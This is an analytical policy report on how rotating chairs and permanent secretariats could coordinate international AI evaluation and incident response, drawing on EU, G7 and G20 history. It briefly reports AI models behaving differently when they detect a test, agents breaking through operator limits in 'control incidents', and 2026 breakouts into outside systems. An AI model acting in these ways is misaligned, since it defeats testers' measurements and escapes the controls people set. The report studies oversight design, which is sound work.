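# Rotating and Permanent Bodies for Coordinating Shared AI Evaluation and Incident Response

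## The work to be coordinated and the ways to organise it

Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI systems, and since November 2024 ten such bodies have worked together in an international network. Shared work of this kind needs a coordinator to call meetings, circulate drafts, keep the test files and chase late members. If an AI system did serious harm in several countries at once, the coordinator would also have to receive the first report and pass on the warning. Governments can rotate the job among members, with each doing it for a year or two, or give it to a permanent office with its own staff. Which works better depends a good deal on what the job involves.

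### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model, usually to find out what it can do. This working definition comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam that a program marks. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so human experts or a second AI model grade them against a written scale. Testers also attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold, and give long tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. "Uplift" studies measure whether a model helps people with a task more than an internet search would.

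Scores depend heavily on how testers run the test. Before the final run, they adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, a step called capability elicitation. If they do too little, they underrate the model. If they tune on the same questions they later report, the score means little, so the guide suggests keeping back 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final run alone. Some differences are harder to see, since two hosting companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, and a model may behave differently when a question hints that it is a test. Two institutes can therefore put identical questions to what they believe is the same model and get different scores.

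### The national institutes and the Network

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its researchers test leading models before and after release, advise officials in Britain and allied governments, and look for remedies for the risks they find. In April 2026 they tested Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other countries then wanted to learn from the institute, a British minister said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

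The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the institute's staff had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. An analyst at Georgetown University told Gold that the institute had far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the big technology companies. It was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Both institutes work with developers under voluntary agreements.

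Governments give several reasons for testing together. Companies sell the same model in many countries, so separate national tests repeat one another, and testers everywhere are short of people, computing power and time. Common methods also let one government use another's results. Language matters too, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, said in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that AI systems spread globally, so "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". He was announcing his own institute's new role, but the argument about duplicated effort is hard to dispute, at least for countries that cannot afford an institute on the British scale.

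The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, joins these institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes it as "intended to be a forum" for technical expertise and sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Incident response is not among them. The Network is not based on a treaty. The members wrote that they "plan" and "intend" to do things, often "as appropriate", and they provided for no budget or secretariat. The United Kingdom has been Network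 Coordinator since December 2025.

### The tasks of shared evaluation

In a joint testing exercise several institutes run agreed tests on the same models and compare what they find. The coordinating work comes down to four tasks:

- agreeing on methods
- dividing up the tests
- comparing the results
- guarding the findings that could help an attacker

Agreement on methods comes slowly. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out members' common ground after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed, for instance, that testers should state their purpose before they begin and report enough detail for others to repeat the test. They could not settle how much testers should share about dangerous capabilities, or how rigid a report template should be. Their first full guidance followed about seven months later, in July 2026. It covers only tests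 that a machine can grade and excludes agents and attacks on safeguards, so it probably deals with the easiest part of the field.

The Network's third joint exercise, which dealt with AI agents and published its results in 2025, is a precedent for dividing the work. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists four Australian organisations that contributed to the two strands. Even a split this simple requires someone to decide who leads each strand and when the work is due.

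The technical details above complicate comparison. Under the Network's guidance, testers should always score by the same criteria, but they may vary prompts between models if the aim is to see each one at its best. They should also keep full logs, including the model version, the hosting company, the code version and every setting. Somebody has to store these logs after the exercise ends, because without them a later team may be unable to interpret the result, let alone repeat it.

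Some findings could almost serve as instructions for an attack. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold methods for bypassing safeguards and test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Published questions also end up in training data, which spoils them for later tests.

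Members may share sensitive findings with only part of the Network. In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments committed to passing sensitive reporting through "appropriate" channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that alliance, so a coordinator who serves all ten might never see the most serious findings.

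### The tasks of incident response

*AI Incident Management*, by NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026), sorts AI incidents into attacks on an AI system, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data, and harms caused by the system's misuse or malfunction. In October 2026, American agencies added a narrower term, "control incident", for cases where AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and break through the limits their operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the definition, which seems to fit the breakouts of 2026, when AI models under test got into outside systems.

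Reporting an incident is a different job from responding to one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, separates them by timing and direction in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A report goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. A response happens in real time and involves everyone affected. The Forum warns governments against assuming that a duty to report gives them the capacity to respond. Developers have an obvious interest in light reporting duties, but the warning is sound whoever gives it. For a group of governments, response involves five tasks:

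- keeping a contact point open at all hours
- verifying the report
- warning those at risk
- acting jointly to contain the harm
- reviewing the case afterwards

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Because this deadline applies on weekends and holidays, the agency needs a duty desk that is staffed on those days too. To coordinate between countries, each government would need a duty desk and an up-to-date list of the other governments' desks.

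Verification means deciding whether AI caused the event, how bad it is and whether other countries need to know. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequence of eight criteria that sorts each case into "escalate" (countries must coordinate), "alert" (they should share information) or "discard". The criteria escalate three kinds of event before anyone has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of control by the developer. A test on ten cases produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

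Sudden, severe incidents gave little trouble, but small harms that accumulate were harder to handle. In one case, an AI system generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. Each image looked moderate on the severity scale, but the total was severe. To catch such a pattern, someone has to keep earlier reports and notice that they share a cause. The designers picked the ten cases themselves, so the cases cannot show that the method is reliable, but they do show that verification requires records of earlier reports as well as speed.

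Warning people is harder than it sounds, because those at risk may not be the ones the incident finally hit. Under the American practices of October 2026, operators should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through them, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders.

Containment mostly means shutting down the agents involved, pausing similar ones and cancelling any passwords or keys they obtained. Ortega proposes that a national agency coordinate this in an emergency. An international coordinator would normally have no such power over a company, so it would have to ask the government that does.

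Review comes last and takes longest. Investigators look for the cause, and the American agencies recommend replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. This work requires access to logs and perhaps to the model itself, possibly months later and under a different chair. Ortega and the American agencies wrote with one country in mind, so applying their task lists to a group of governments involves some guesswork.

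### Planned work and unplanned work

Most evaluation work can be scheduled. Network members meet alongside AI conferences and summits whose dates are known well in advance: San Diego in December 2025, India in February 2026, and Seoul in July. In April 2026 a British minister promised the guidance on evaluation for July, and members finished it that month. Such a group can plan a change of chair around its deadlines, and if the new chair needs a month to settle in, a document comes out a month late.

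Incidents cannot be planned for in this way. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A coordinator in the second week of a term, with an outdated contact list and no practice, could issue a warning too late for it to be useful.

The distinction between scheduled evaluation and emergency work is imperfect. Testing before release has to fit the developer's launch date, which can move, and some harms are not discrete events. Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions" and give the example of psychological harm from chatbots, which is spread thinly over a huge number of users and has no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.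 For such harms the team proposes steady monitoring, with an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, which is much closer to scheduled evaluation than to emergency work.

### Chairs, secretariats and the designs that combine them

A chair leads the meetings and sets the agenda. A secretariat does the daily work of drafting papers, keeping files and contact lists, running the shared servers and answering the telephone. One government can do both, and often does in small groups. The common designs differ in how they allocate the two roles.

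| Design | Who leads | Who does the daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating chair | One member for a fixed term, usually six months to two years | The chair's own officials, unless the group adds a secretariat |
| Consortium | Members share the lead, often by topic | Members divide the work, with no central staff or very few |
| Permanent secretariat | Any chair, fixed or rotating | A standing office with its own staff and budget, which serves all members |
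| Hosted secretariat | Any chair, fixed or rotating | A permanent secretariat inside one member's government or an existing international organisation |
| Hybrid | A rotating chair | A permanent secretariat |

A group with a rotating chair can also use a troika, in which the past, present and next chairs work together to smooth the handover.

Arguments about rotation tend to treat the chair and the secretariat as one role. Critics who complain that every handover wipes out the group's memory are talking about files, contacts and drafts. These are the secretariat's work, and a small permanent office could maintain them while the chair continued to rotate. Governments also fear that a permanent arrangement would let one country dominate, but this is mostly a concern about the agenda, which the chair controls. The two roles cannot be fully separated, because an office that writes every first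 draft has some influence over the outcome, whoever is chairing. They overlap in the Network, where Britain, as coordinator for 2026, also led the work of turning members' discussions into written guidance.

### What to judge a coordinator by

Continuity is the extent to which knowledge, priorities and contacts survive a change of chair or staff. One can check it after any handover by asking whether the new coordinator can repeat last year's test from the old files.

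A neutral coordinator takes no side on the matter under discussion, while an impartial one treats all members equally, even if it holds a strong view of its own. The American institute is a useful example because it states its position openly. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In February 2026 NIST (2026) announced that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions went on. It could therefore hardly be neutral in a dispute over testing standards that might feed into foreign regulation, but it could still be impartial. Other governments have interests too, even if they advertise them less. Neutrality can be judged by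 whether the coordinator argues its own position on the disputed point, and impartiality by whether every member entitled to a draft, a result or a warning gets it at the same time.

Resourcing covers the money, staff, computing power and access to AI models that the job requires, and who supplies them. A budget that stays in place when the chair moves on is a good sign. Model access is harder to secure because no government can just vote it through. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the British institute was testing the latest generation again by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology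 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British agreements are between developers and one national institute, so they would not automatically pass to the next chair, which would start with whatever access its own institute had.

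## What theories of international cooperation predict

A government that becomes coordinator brings its own interests, along with its staff and its access to models. Political scientists have studied why other governments accept this, and what they would gain or lose by hiring permanent officials instead. Their examples come mostly from trade, finance, arms control and the environment, so applying their theories to AI evaluation requires some extrapolation.

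### Why governments give a chair power

Governments regularly let a chair run their negotiations, even though they guard their authority closely. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) attributes this to three problems that arise when many equal parties negotiate without a leader: the agenda becomes unmanageable, the parties miss deals that would benefit them all, and nobody can speak for the group. He argues that governments respond by giving the chair control of the agenda, a role as broker and the right to represent them.

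Some agendas are simply too long. Others go round in circles, even when everyone behaves sensibly. As an invented example, suppose three institutes must choose one priority for joint testing, and rank the options like this:

- Institute A: cyberattacks, then biological weapons, then minority languages
- Institute B: biological weapons, then minority languages, then cyberattacks
- Institute C: minority languages, then cyberattacks, then biological weapons

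Two of the three prefer cyberattacks to biological weapons, two prefer biological weapons to languages, and two prefer languages to cyberattacks. Whatever they pick, a majority prefers another option. They keep arguing until someone sets the order of the votes.

Brokerage deals with negotiators' habit of hiding what they would accept. They hide it because a party that admits its minimum will probably get no more than that. If everyone does this, talks can collapse even though a deal was possible. A chair can meet each party in private, work out which terms they would all accept, and write a single draft based on those terms. The Network's dispute over sharing findings about dangerous capabilities looks like a case for a broker, provided some members would accept more than they admit in meetings.

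Representation matters when a group depends on outsiders. The members cannot all negotiate at once, so they authorise someone to speak for them. For AI institutes, the important outsiders include the developers whose models the institutes want to test.

### How a chair can tilt the outcome

The same powers give the chair an advantage over the other parties. It learns their limits in confidential meetings, while each of them knows only its own. The chair also tends to know the subject and the rules of procedure better, largely because a secretariat supplies that knowledge. When the chair bargains with outsiders, the members cannot easily tell how hard it tried.

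The other part is control of procedure. The chair decides when the group meets, who speaks, which draft the group discusses and how to summarise what was agreed. In the invented example above, the chair can determine the result by choosing the order of votes. If the institutes vote first between cyberattacks and biological weapons, cyberattacks win and then lose to languages. If they vote first between biological weapons and languages, biological weapons win and then lose to cyberattacks.

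Tallberg assumes that chairs use these advantages for their own benefit. Usually there are several deals that all parties would prefer to no deal. Suppose members would accept any delay between 30 and 60 days before publishing a dangerous finding. A chair that favours openness would draft a text with 30 days, and a more secretive chair would draft one with 60. Either text would be better for the members than deadlock, even though it reflects the chair's preference. A biased chair can therefore be very effective, and members who object to the bias may still be better off than they would be without a chair.

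Voting rules limit how far a chair can steer an agreement. Under majority voting, a chair can leave out the members who object most. Where everyone must agree, fewer deals are possible, so the chair has fewer to choose from. *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2011) examines four United Nations negotiations that ran by consensus or unanimity and finds that chairs pushed their own proposals in all four, with varying success. The paper selected cases with active chairs, so they cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a consensus rule does not fully prevent it. The paper also argues that a vague mandate gives a chair more room. *The Chair in the UN Context* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2005) likewise reports that chairs exploit gaps in the mandate, and adds that they need political support to succeed.

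The Network's members can probably refuse any text they dislike, which protects them against a slanted final document. This power protects them much less against a coordinator that schedules its favourite subject first or circulates a draft two days before the deadline.

Tallberg also sets out a rival view from sociologists of institutions, who expect officials to do what people regard as proper in their role. People expect a chair to be neutral, so a chair caught favouring itself loses trust and, with it, most of its ability to persuade. On this view, governments may also choose rotation because it looks fair and other groups already use it, whether or not it works well. If a chair has a strong national interest and a good chance of hiding its bias, Tallberg expects it to take advantage, while the sociologists expect restraint. Tallberg tested his theory mainly on the European Union, in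 *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, and found that governments in the chair steered outcomes their way.

### Rotating chairs, elected chairs and appointed officials

In Tallberg's theory, the way a group picks its chair determines how closely members watch the chair. He expects members to do little policing of a rotating chair, because each government will eventually get the same privilege and the end of the term limits the damage. The main worry with rotation is discontinuity. Tallberg derives this leniency from the theory in his 2006 article, which contains no data, although it is often repeated as a finding.

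When members elect a chair from one of the member states, discontinuity is a minor concern because the post need not rotate on a timetable. The greater concern is that one government could hold a powerful position with no guarantee that the others will get a turn. Members therefore look for a candidate with moderate or weak views on the issue. They may also set term limits or appoint two co-chairs who monitor each other.

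Appointed international officials have no government to favour, but they usually favour the aims of the organisation that employs them and tend to side with the members that want to pursue those aims furthest. Tallberg thinks the effect is spread across governments and is small for any one of them, because the members that want to go furthest on one subject are seldom the same ones on the next.

Blavoukos and Bourantonis, citing Tallberg's later work, point out that members lose two of the usual ways to control an agent when the chair rotates, because the chair does not need anyone's approval to get the post and cannot earn a second term by behaving well. If members of the Network elected their chair, they could pass over the American institute, an open advocate for American interests, in a year when they were arguing about standards that affect American companies. Under strict rotation they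 would have to accept it, or any other member with a large stake in the dispute, when its turn came.

In Tallberg's theory, an appointed official runs the meeting, while a secretariat mostly provides expertise to whoever is in the chair. The theory is therefore a better guide to who should lead than to who should keep the files.

### The case for a permanent office, and for doing without one

*Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) argues that governments set up formal organisations, rather than simply meeting, because such organisations offer centralisation and independence. Centralisation means a stable structure with staff who manage the common work. Independence means that those staff can act with some autonomy, within limits that the members set. For AI incidents, a central office can keep one shared contact list in place of a separate one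 for each government, and an independent office could check a report of harm without being part of the developer's government or the victim's.

Many international groups operate without a treaty or an office, and such groups can last for decades. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, define an informal organisation as a group of states that share an expectation about their purpose and meet regularly, with no binding agreement and no independent secretariat. The Network fits this definition almost exactly. Their list has 29 such groups, with between 4 and 131 members, and the oldest had lasted 55 years.

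They give four reasons to prefer the informal version: governments keep more of their autonomy, can change course when circumstances change, control who sees what, and spend less time negotiating. Control over information is especially important for groups that handle secrets. The Club de Berne has brought together Western intelligence services since 1971 to exchange classified information, and outsiders still know little about how it works. An AI network with findings that could help an attacker has similar reasons to limit access.

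Vabulas and Snidal compare rotating and permanent bodies briefly and fairly evenly. A rotating host lets governments keep more sovereignty and gives them less reason to fear that staff will act on their own, but governments lose the services of an independent office, and hosts often want more say over the agenda of their own meeting. Vabulas and Snidal also describe how governments can deliberately use impermanence to keep a secretariat from becoming independent.

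The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because informal groups do only part of what formal organisations do. Vabulas and Snidal credit informal groups with three of the five kinds of centralisation that formal organisations provide: producing things jointly, pooling resources and agreeing on norms. They leave out managing operations and providing day-to-day support for contact between governments. Informal groups can therefore produce joint tests and written guidance, but a round-the-clock duty desk falls under the functions left out.

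Theorists still disagree about emergencies. Vabulas and Snidal list speed in a crisis as a strength of informal arrangements, because leaders can confer without going through a bureaucracy. In August 2011, for example, the G20 countries held an unannounced conference call about falling markets. But everybody could see the markets falling, and each government had a finance ministry to keep it informed. An AI incident may begin as an odd report to one agency in one country. Informal arrangements do little to ensure that ministers hear of such an incident, though they help ministers decide quickly once they know.

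In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue that states also delegate because cooperation becomes harder as an organisation grows in size and scope. They distinguish delegation, in which states hand tasks to international staff, from pooling, in which states decide together and may give up a veto. *Soft Pooling* (2024) describes how states can decide together through informal groups without creating legal duties or delegating authority. By Hooghe and Marks's reasoning, ten institutes that only agree on test methods need little staff. If the same ten took on incident response, or if the membership doubled, the case for an office would be stronger, and no member would have to give up a veto to create it.

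All of this assumes that governments choose the design that suits the job. Roger (2016) doubts this in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, arguing that informal bodies often exist because they let independent agencies in powerful states run their own foreign contacts and help politicians get round opponents at home. He supports this with a statistical analysis of formal and informal organisations created from 1950 onwards. His argument fits a network of technical agencies well. If Roger is right, the absence of a secretariat is weak evidence about whether the members need one, since the largest agencies may prefer the current arrangement.

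### Permanent staff with aims of their own

The standard objection to a permanent office comes from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that knows more about it and wants slightly different things. Staff who work on a subject for ten years will know more than the officials who supervise them. They may use this knowledge to enlarge their budget, widen their mandate or protect their procedures. Vabulas and Snidal cite earlier research on organisations that gained powers their founders never intended, or grew so proud of their expertise that they lost touch with the outside world. In AI evaluation, permanent staff might defend an outdated test because they wrote it.

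The objection is fair, but it also applies to a rotating chair, which is an agent with its own national aims. Members can discipline a permanent office more easily in some respects than a government in the chair, because they can refuse the office's budget, replace its director or give it a mandate that expires. They cannot do any of this to a fellow member. Vabulas and Snidal themselves note that few secretariats are truly independent and that states usually keep some control.

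This reply becomes weaker over time, though, because members grow more dependent on a permanent office even if it is biased, whereas a biased chair leaves after a year. Members also need enough expertise to notice the bias, which the smaller institutes may lack. It is probably sensible to give permanent staff the work where drift would be easy to see, such as contact lists, logs and the duty desk, and to be more careful about giving them the drafting of standards.

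### What a handover costs

None of these theories quantifies discontinuity, but a simple model can show what its size would depend on. The model is illustrative and uses no data from any real body.

If a new chair starts with no effectiveness and improves steadily until it is fully effective after r months, it works at half strength on average during those months, so each term loses the equivalent of r/2 months of work. Over a term of T months, where T is at least r, average effectiveness is 1 - r/(2T). If an incident is equally likely on any day of the term, the chance that it falls in the first r months is r/T. The table uses r = 3 and also shows how long a member of a ten-member group waits from one turn to the next.

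| Length of term | Average effectiveness | Chance that an incident falls in the learning period | Time from one turn to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 5 years |
| 12 months | 87.5% | 25% | 10 years |
| 24 months | 93.75% | 12.5% | 20 years |

The middle row looks tolerable for planned work but much less so for incidents, because one in four would reach a coordinator that is still learning.

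If permanent staff do 60 per cent of the work with no loss at handovers, average effectiveness with a 12-month term becomes 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.875) = 95 per cent. That is slightly better than a 24-month term without permanent staff, and each member still gets a turn every ten years.

The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. The least favourable to rotation is that a new chair starts from zero. If a good handover let it start at half strength, a 12-month term would average 93.75 per cent, the same as doubling the term. A troika might achieve much of that gain without any permanent staff. The model also treats all members alike. Because only the ratio of r to T matters, a small institute that needs six months to settle into a 12-month term does as badly as a well-staffed one with a six-month term.

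The assumption about staff is too optimistic, because permanent staff also resign and retire. If each stays three years and needs three months to learn the job, the 95 per cent falls to 92.5. That is still an improvement, and it helps that staff seldom all leave at once.

For incident response, the most doubtful step in the calculation is adding the two shares together, because each stage of a response has to wait for the one before. If only the chair can authorise a warning, excellent staff may have it ready within the hour and then have to wait for a chair who started last week. In the extreme case, the staff's 60 per cent adds nothing and the average drops back to 87.5. A permanent office would help with incidents only if its staff could send at least a first alert on their own authority, which is the kind of independence that worries principal-agent theorists.

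### Whether "my turn will come" holds

The table also shows that longer terms improve continuity but lengthen the wait for a turn. A longer wait could weaken Tallberg's case for leniency, which depends on the expectation of a turn.

Suppose ten members take turns chairing for a year, and each chair biases decisions in its own favor, gaining 9 points while every other member loses 1. After ten years, every member has gained 9 and lost 9, so they break even and have no reason to object. If chairs also broker deals that would otherwise have failed, every member gains overall.

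A decade is a long time in this field, however. The oldest AI institutes are about three years old, and the minister who tolerates a biased chair today will rarely be in office when other members return the favour. Suppose the group has a 10 per cent chance each year of dissolving or ceasing to matter. The member at the end of the queue can expect to lose about 6.1 points while waiting and gain only about 3.5 from its turn. The member at the front gains its 9 points at once and can expect to lose about 5.5 afterwards. Members therefore have reason to fight over the order of the queue, which ought to be a formality.

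Unequal capacity does even more damage. A chair can exploit its position only if it has people to read the drafts, hold the private meetings and prepare the texts. If a small institute could extract only 3 points from its year as chair, while its better-staffed partners each extracted 9 from theirs, it would end the decade 6 points down even if the group were certain to survive. It would also have paid for its year as chair. A very large member may also care little about its turn, because the developers on its territory and its large technical staff give it influence every year.

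The EU is a partial counterexample. Its 27 governments still rotate the Council presidency, even though each now waits thirteen and a half years between six-month turns. But they bargain with one another every week on hundreds of subjects, so a government that loses out under one presidency can win concessions elsewhere. Ten AI institutes that meet a few times a year have fewer chances to make up for such losses.

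On these numbers, members of a ten-country group have good reason to watch a rotating chair more closely than Tallberg expects. The weakest members have the most reason to do so but the fewest staff. A shared secretariat would also help them. Tallberg describes such an office as a store of technical and procedural knowledge that the chair can draw on, so a small institute could run its year with the same support as a large one, and turns as chair would be closer to equal in value.

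## Histories of rotating presidencies and the limits of their capacity

The European Union rotated its chair every six months for half a century, and as the chair's work grew, it tried a troika, joint programmes and a larger secretariat. Its records give figures for costs that theorists can only assume. Other groups have had different problems with rotation, mostly political ones that money would not have solved.

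### How a chore became an office of power

The practice began in the early 1950s in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, whose six members took turns chairing the council of ministers for three months each. *From Procedural Chore to Political Prestige* (Hayes-Renshaw, 2007) describes the work as largely setting dates and booking rooms for a small number of meetings. The Treaty of Rome lengthened the term to six months. Belgium served the first of these terms, from January to June 1958, followed by West Germany and France (Navracsics, *The Predictably Unexpected Event*).

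At first the European Commission, the permanent executive, set most of the agenda and brokered compromises. In 1965 France began a boycott of council meetings that lasted several months, partly over the Commission's proposals for financing farm policy. After that, governments were less willing to let the Commission mediate, and the chair took over that role. In the 1970s governments began to hold regular summits and coordinate their foreign policies, and they put the chair in charge of both. As majority voting spread in the 1980s, the chair had to judge when enough members agreed to call a vote.

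By 2007 a typical six-month presidency ran about 40 ministerial meetings and 2,000 preparatory ones. Governments increased the staff of their Brussels offices by as much as a quarter to handle the work, partly because the presiding country had to send two people to each meeting, one to chair it neutrally and another, usually more junior, to argue the national position. This rule is expensive but sensible, and a group of AI institutes could copy it for meetings where the coordinator has a stake in the outcome.

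Governments also learned to use the presidency to promote their own priorities. Finland started campaigning in 1997 for a new EU policy towards Russia and the north, and timed the campaign to end with a ministerial conference during its term in late 1999. Austria, a long-standing opponent of genetically modified crops, scheduled a public debate and a special conference on them during its term in 2006, although no vote was due.

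The presidency of the Council of the European Union still rotates every six months, although complaints that the term is too short started early. An official report in 1975 recommended twelve months. Another, in 1979, complained of "the virtual breakdown in Council work" under some bad presidencies, according to Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*. *Reforming the EU Presidency?*, by Schout and van Schaik, notes that the complaints went on for decades and that the system proved hard to reform.

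### What a term cost

Slovenia, then France, held the EU Council presidency in 2008. Slovenia, with two million people, had joined the EU only four years earlier. *The Slovenian Presidency of the EU Council* (Kajnč, 2008) reports that it set aside €62 million, and Cafébabel reports that it hired 315 new civil servants. It still had to use students, some in posts with real responsibility. It also relied on eight other member states, mostly France, to do the presidency's local work in countries outside the EU.

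France spent €151.5 million on its presidency, not counting security or extra staff, according to *Rapport d'information* (Krattinger, 2009), a French Senate report on an inquiry by the national auditors. The auditors put the full cost at around €175 million. Earlier French terms cost €14.1 million in 1995 and €56.9 million in 2000, though the older figures are less complete. The auditors also collected totals for the five presidencies before France's. The last column below shows each total divided by the country's population.

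| Presidency | Cost (million euros) | Cost per inhabitant (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, early 2006 | 70 | 8 |
| Finland, late 2006 | 78 | 15 |
| Germany, early 2007 | 180 | 2 |
| Portugal, late 2007 | 70 | 7 |
| Slovenia, early 2008 | 80 | 40 |
| France, late 2008 | 152 | 2 |

These figures are rough because governments counted different things. Kajnč gives €87 million for Austria, and her €62 million for Slovenia is well below the auditors' €80 million. Even at the lower figure, the presidency cost about thirteen times as much per Slovenian as per French resident. Some of the expense is the same whatever the size of the country, so that part costs small members more per resident.

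France spent little of its presidency money on coordination. The office that coordinated the whole presidency had 22 staff and cost less than €1.5 million over twenty months. About half of the main budget paid for events that France chose to hold. A summit of Mediterranean leaders cost €16.6 million, and decorating the Arc de Triomphe cost more than €600,000. A group of AI institutes could do without such events, so its chair might need only a small office, plus the computing power and technical staff that an EU presidency never had to provide.

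Rotation also wastes some of what each host builds. France spent €2.6 million on accreditation software that the ministries involved were not going to use again. Most of Slovenia's extra staff left as soon as its first presidency ended (Lange and Svetličič, 2024, *Slovenia's First and Second EU Council Presidency*). After its second presidency, in 2021, Slovenia kept that term's extra staff for three more months so that they could pass on what they had learned.

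### How the EU coped with turnover

Member governments adopted the troika in 1981, mainly for foreign policy. It let the country in the chair call on its predecessor and successor for diplomatic support. In the 1990s the members rearranged the order of rotation so that every troika would include at least one of the larger states. In 1999 they replaced the troika with a team made up of the chair, a Commissioner and a new permanent representative for foreign policy.

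The troika did not stop priorities from changing every six months. So in 2002 the governments agreed that six successive chairs would write a three-year programme together, each year's two chairs would write an annual one, and every chair would add its own. This proved too cumbersome, and in 2006 the governments replaced the two joint programmes with a single 18-month programme, written by the three successive chairs whose terms it covered.

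Germany, Portugal and Slovenia were the first such trio. In Kajnč's account, Slovenia gained the most because the drafting forced its ministries to start early, go through every file and see how many more staff they needed. Slovenian officials also accompanied Portuguese officials to the meetings Portugal chaired in the six months before the handover. During its own presidency, Slovenia continued Germany's work on Central Asia and Portugal's on Africa, although it had no particular interest in either.

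The trio did much less during its members' terms. They had discussed sharing the chairing of some groups but hardly did so, and on some issues they were one another's toughest opponents. Officials who had got to know each other while drafting the programme moved to other jobs. Kajnč concludes that continuity depended more on political will than on the trio, and that the EU needed some longer-term posts, which the Lisbon Treaty created in 2009. Her evidence comes from one trio, but it suggests that the arrangement is better at training an inexperienced chair than at holding three governments to a common plan.

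The permanent secretariat did more for continuity day to day. Its officials wrote the minutes, briefed the chair before meetings and helped to draft each incoming programme. They also gave the chair confidential notes on tactics and on what other members wanted. New and small members depended on this help most. Tallberg (2007) interviewed leaders and officials for *Bargaining Power in the European Council* and found that large states, with plenty of their own staff, were less inclined to take the secretariat's advice. Each presidency could decide how much help to accept, so the secretariat's knowledge of past work was useful only to governments that chose to draw on it.

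The EU also made exceptions where rotation worked poorly. The committee that prepared the finance ministers' meetings elected its own president for two years, and secretariat officials chaired some minor groups. If an issue was likely to be settled in the next term, the incoming presidency could start chairing the discussions early. The same rule would suit a joint AI test that begins under one coordinator and ends under another.

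### The G7 and G20: each host starts again

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which adds large emerging economies and the European and African Unions, have no permanent secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write that the G7's small support team changes with each presidency, so continuity depends on informal contacts. They warn that such light arrangements can lead to irregular records and lost knowledge. The G20 relies on a troika to pass on what the last host learned.

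In 2026 that troika broke down. Its members should have been South Africa, the United States and Britain, as the past, present and next chairs. The United States had already boycotted much of South Africa's presidency in 2025, including the leaders' summit. When the United States took over that December, it barred South Africa from the meetings, according to Vanguard's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025). Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026) reports that President Trump repeated claims about the treatment of white South Africans, which Pretoria rejects, and accused South Africa of refusing to hand over the presidency properly. South Africa stepped back from G20 activities in January 2026.

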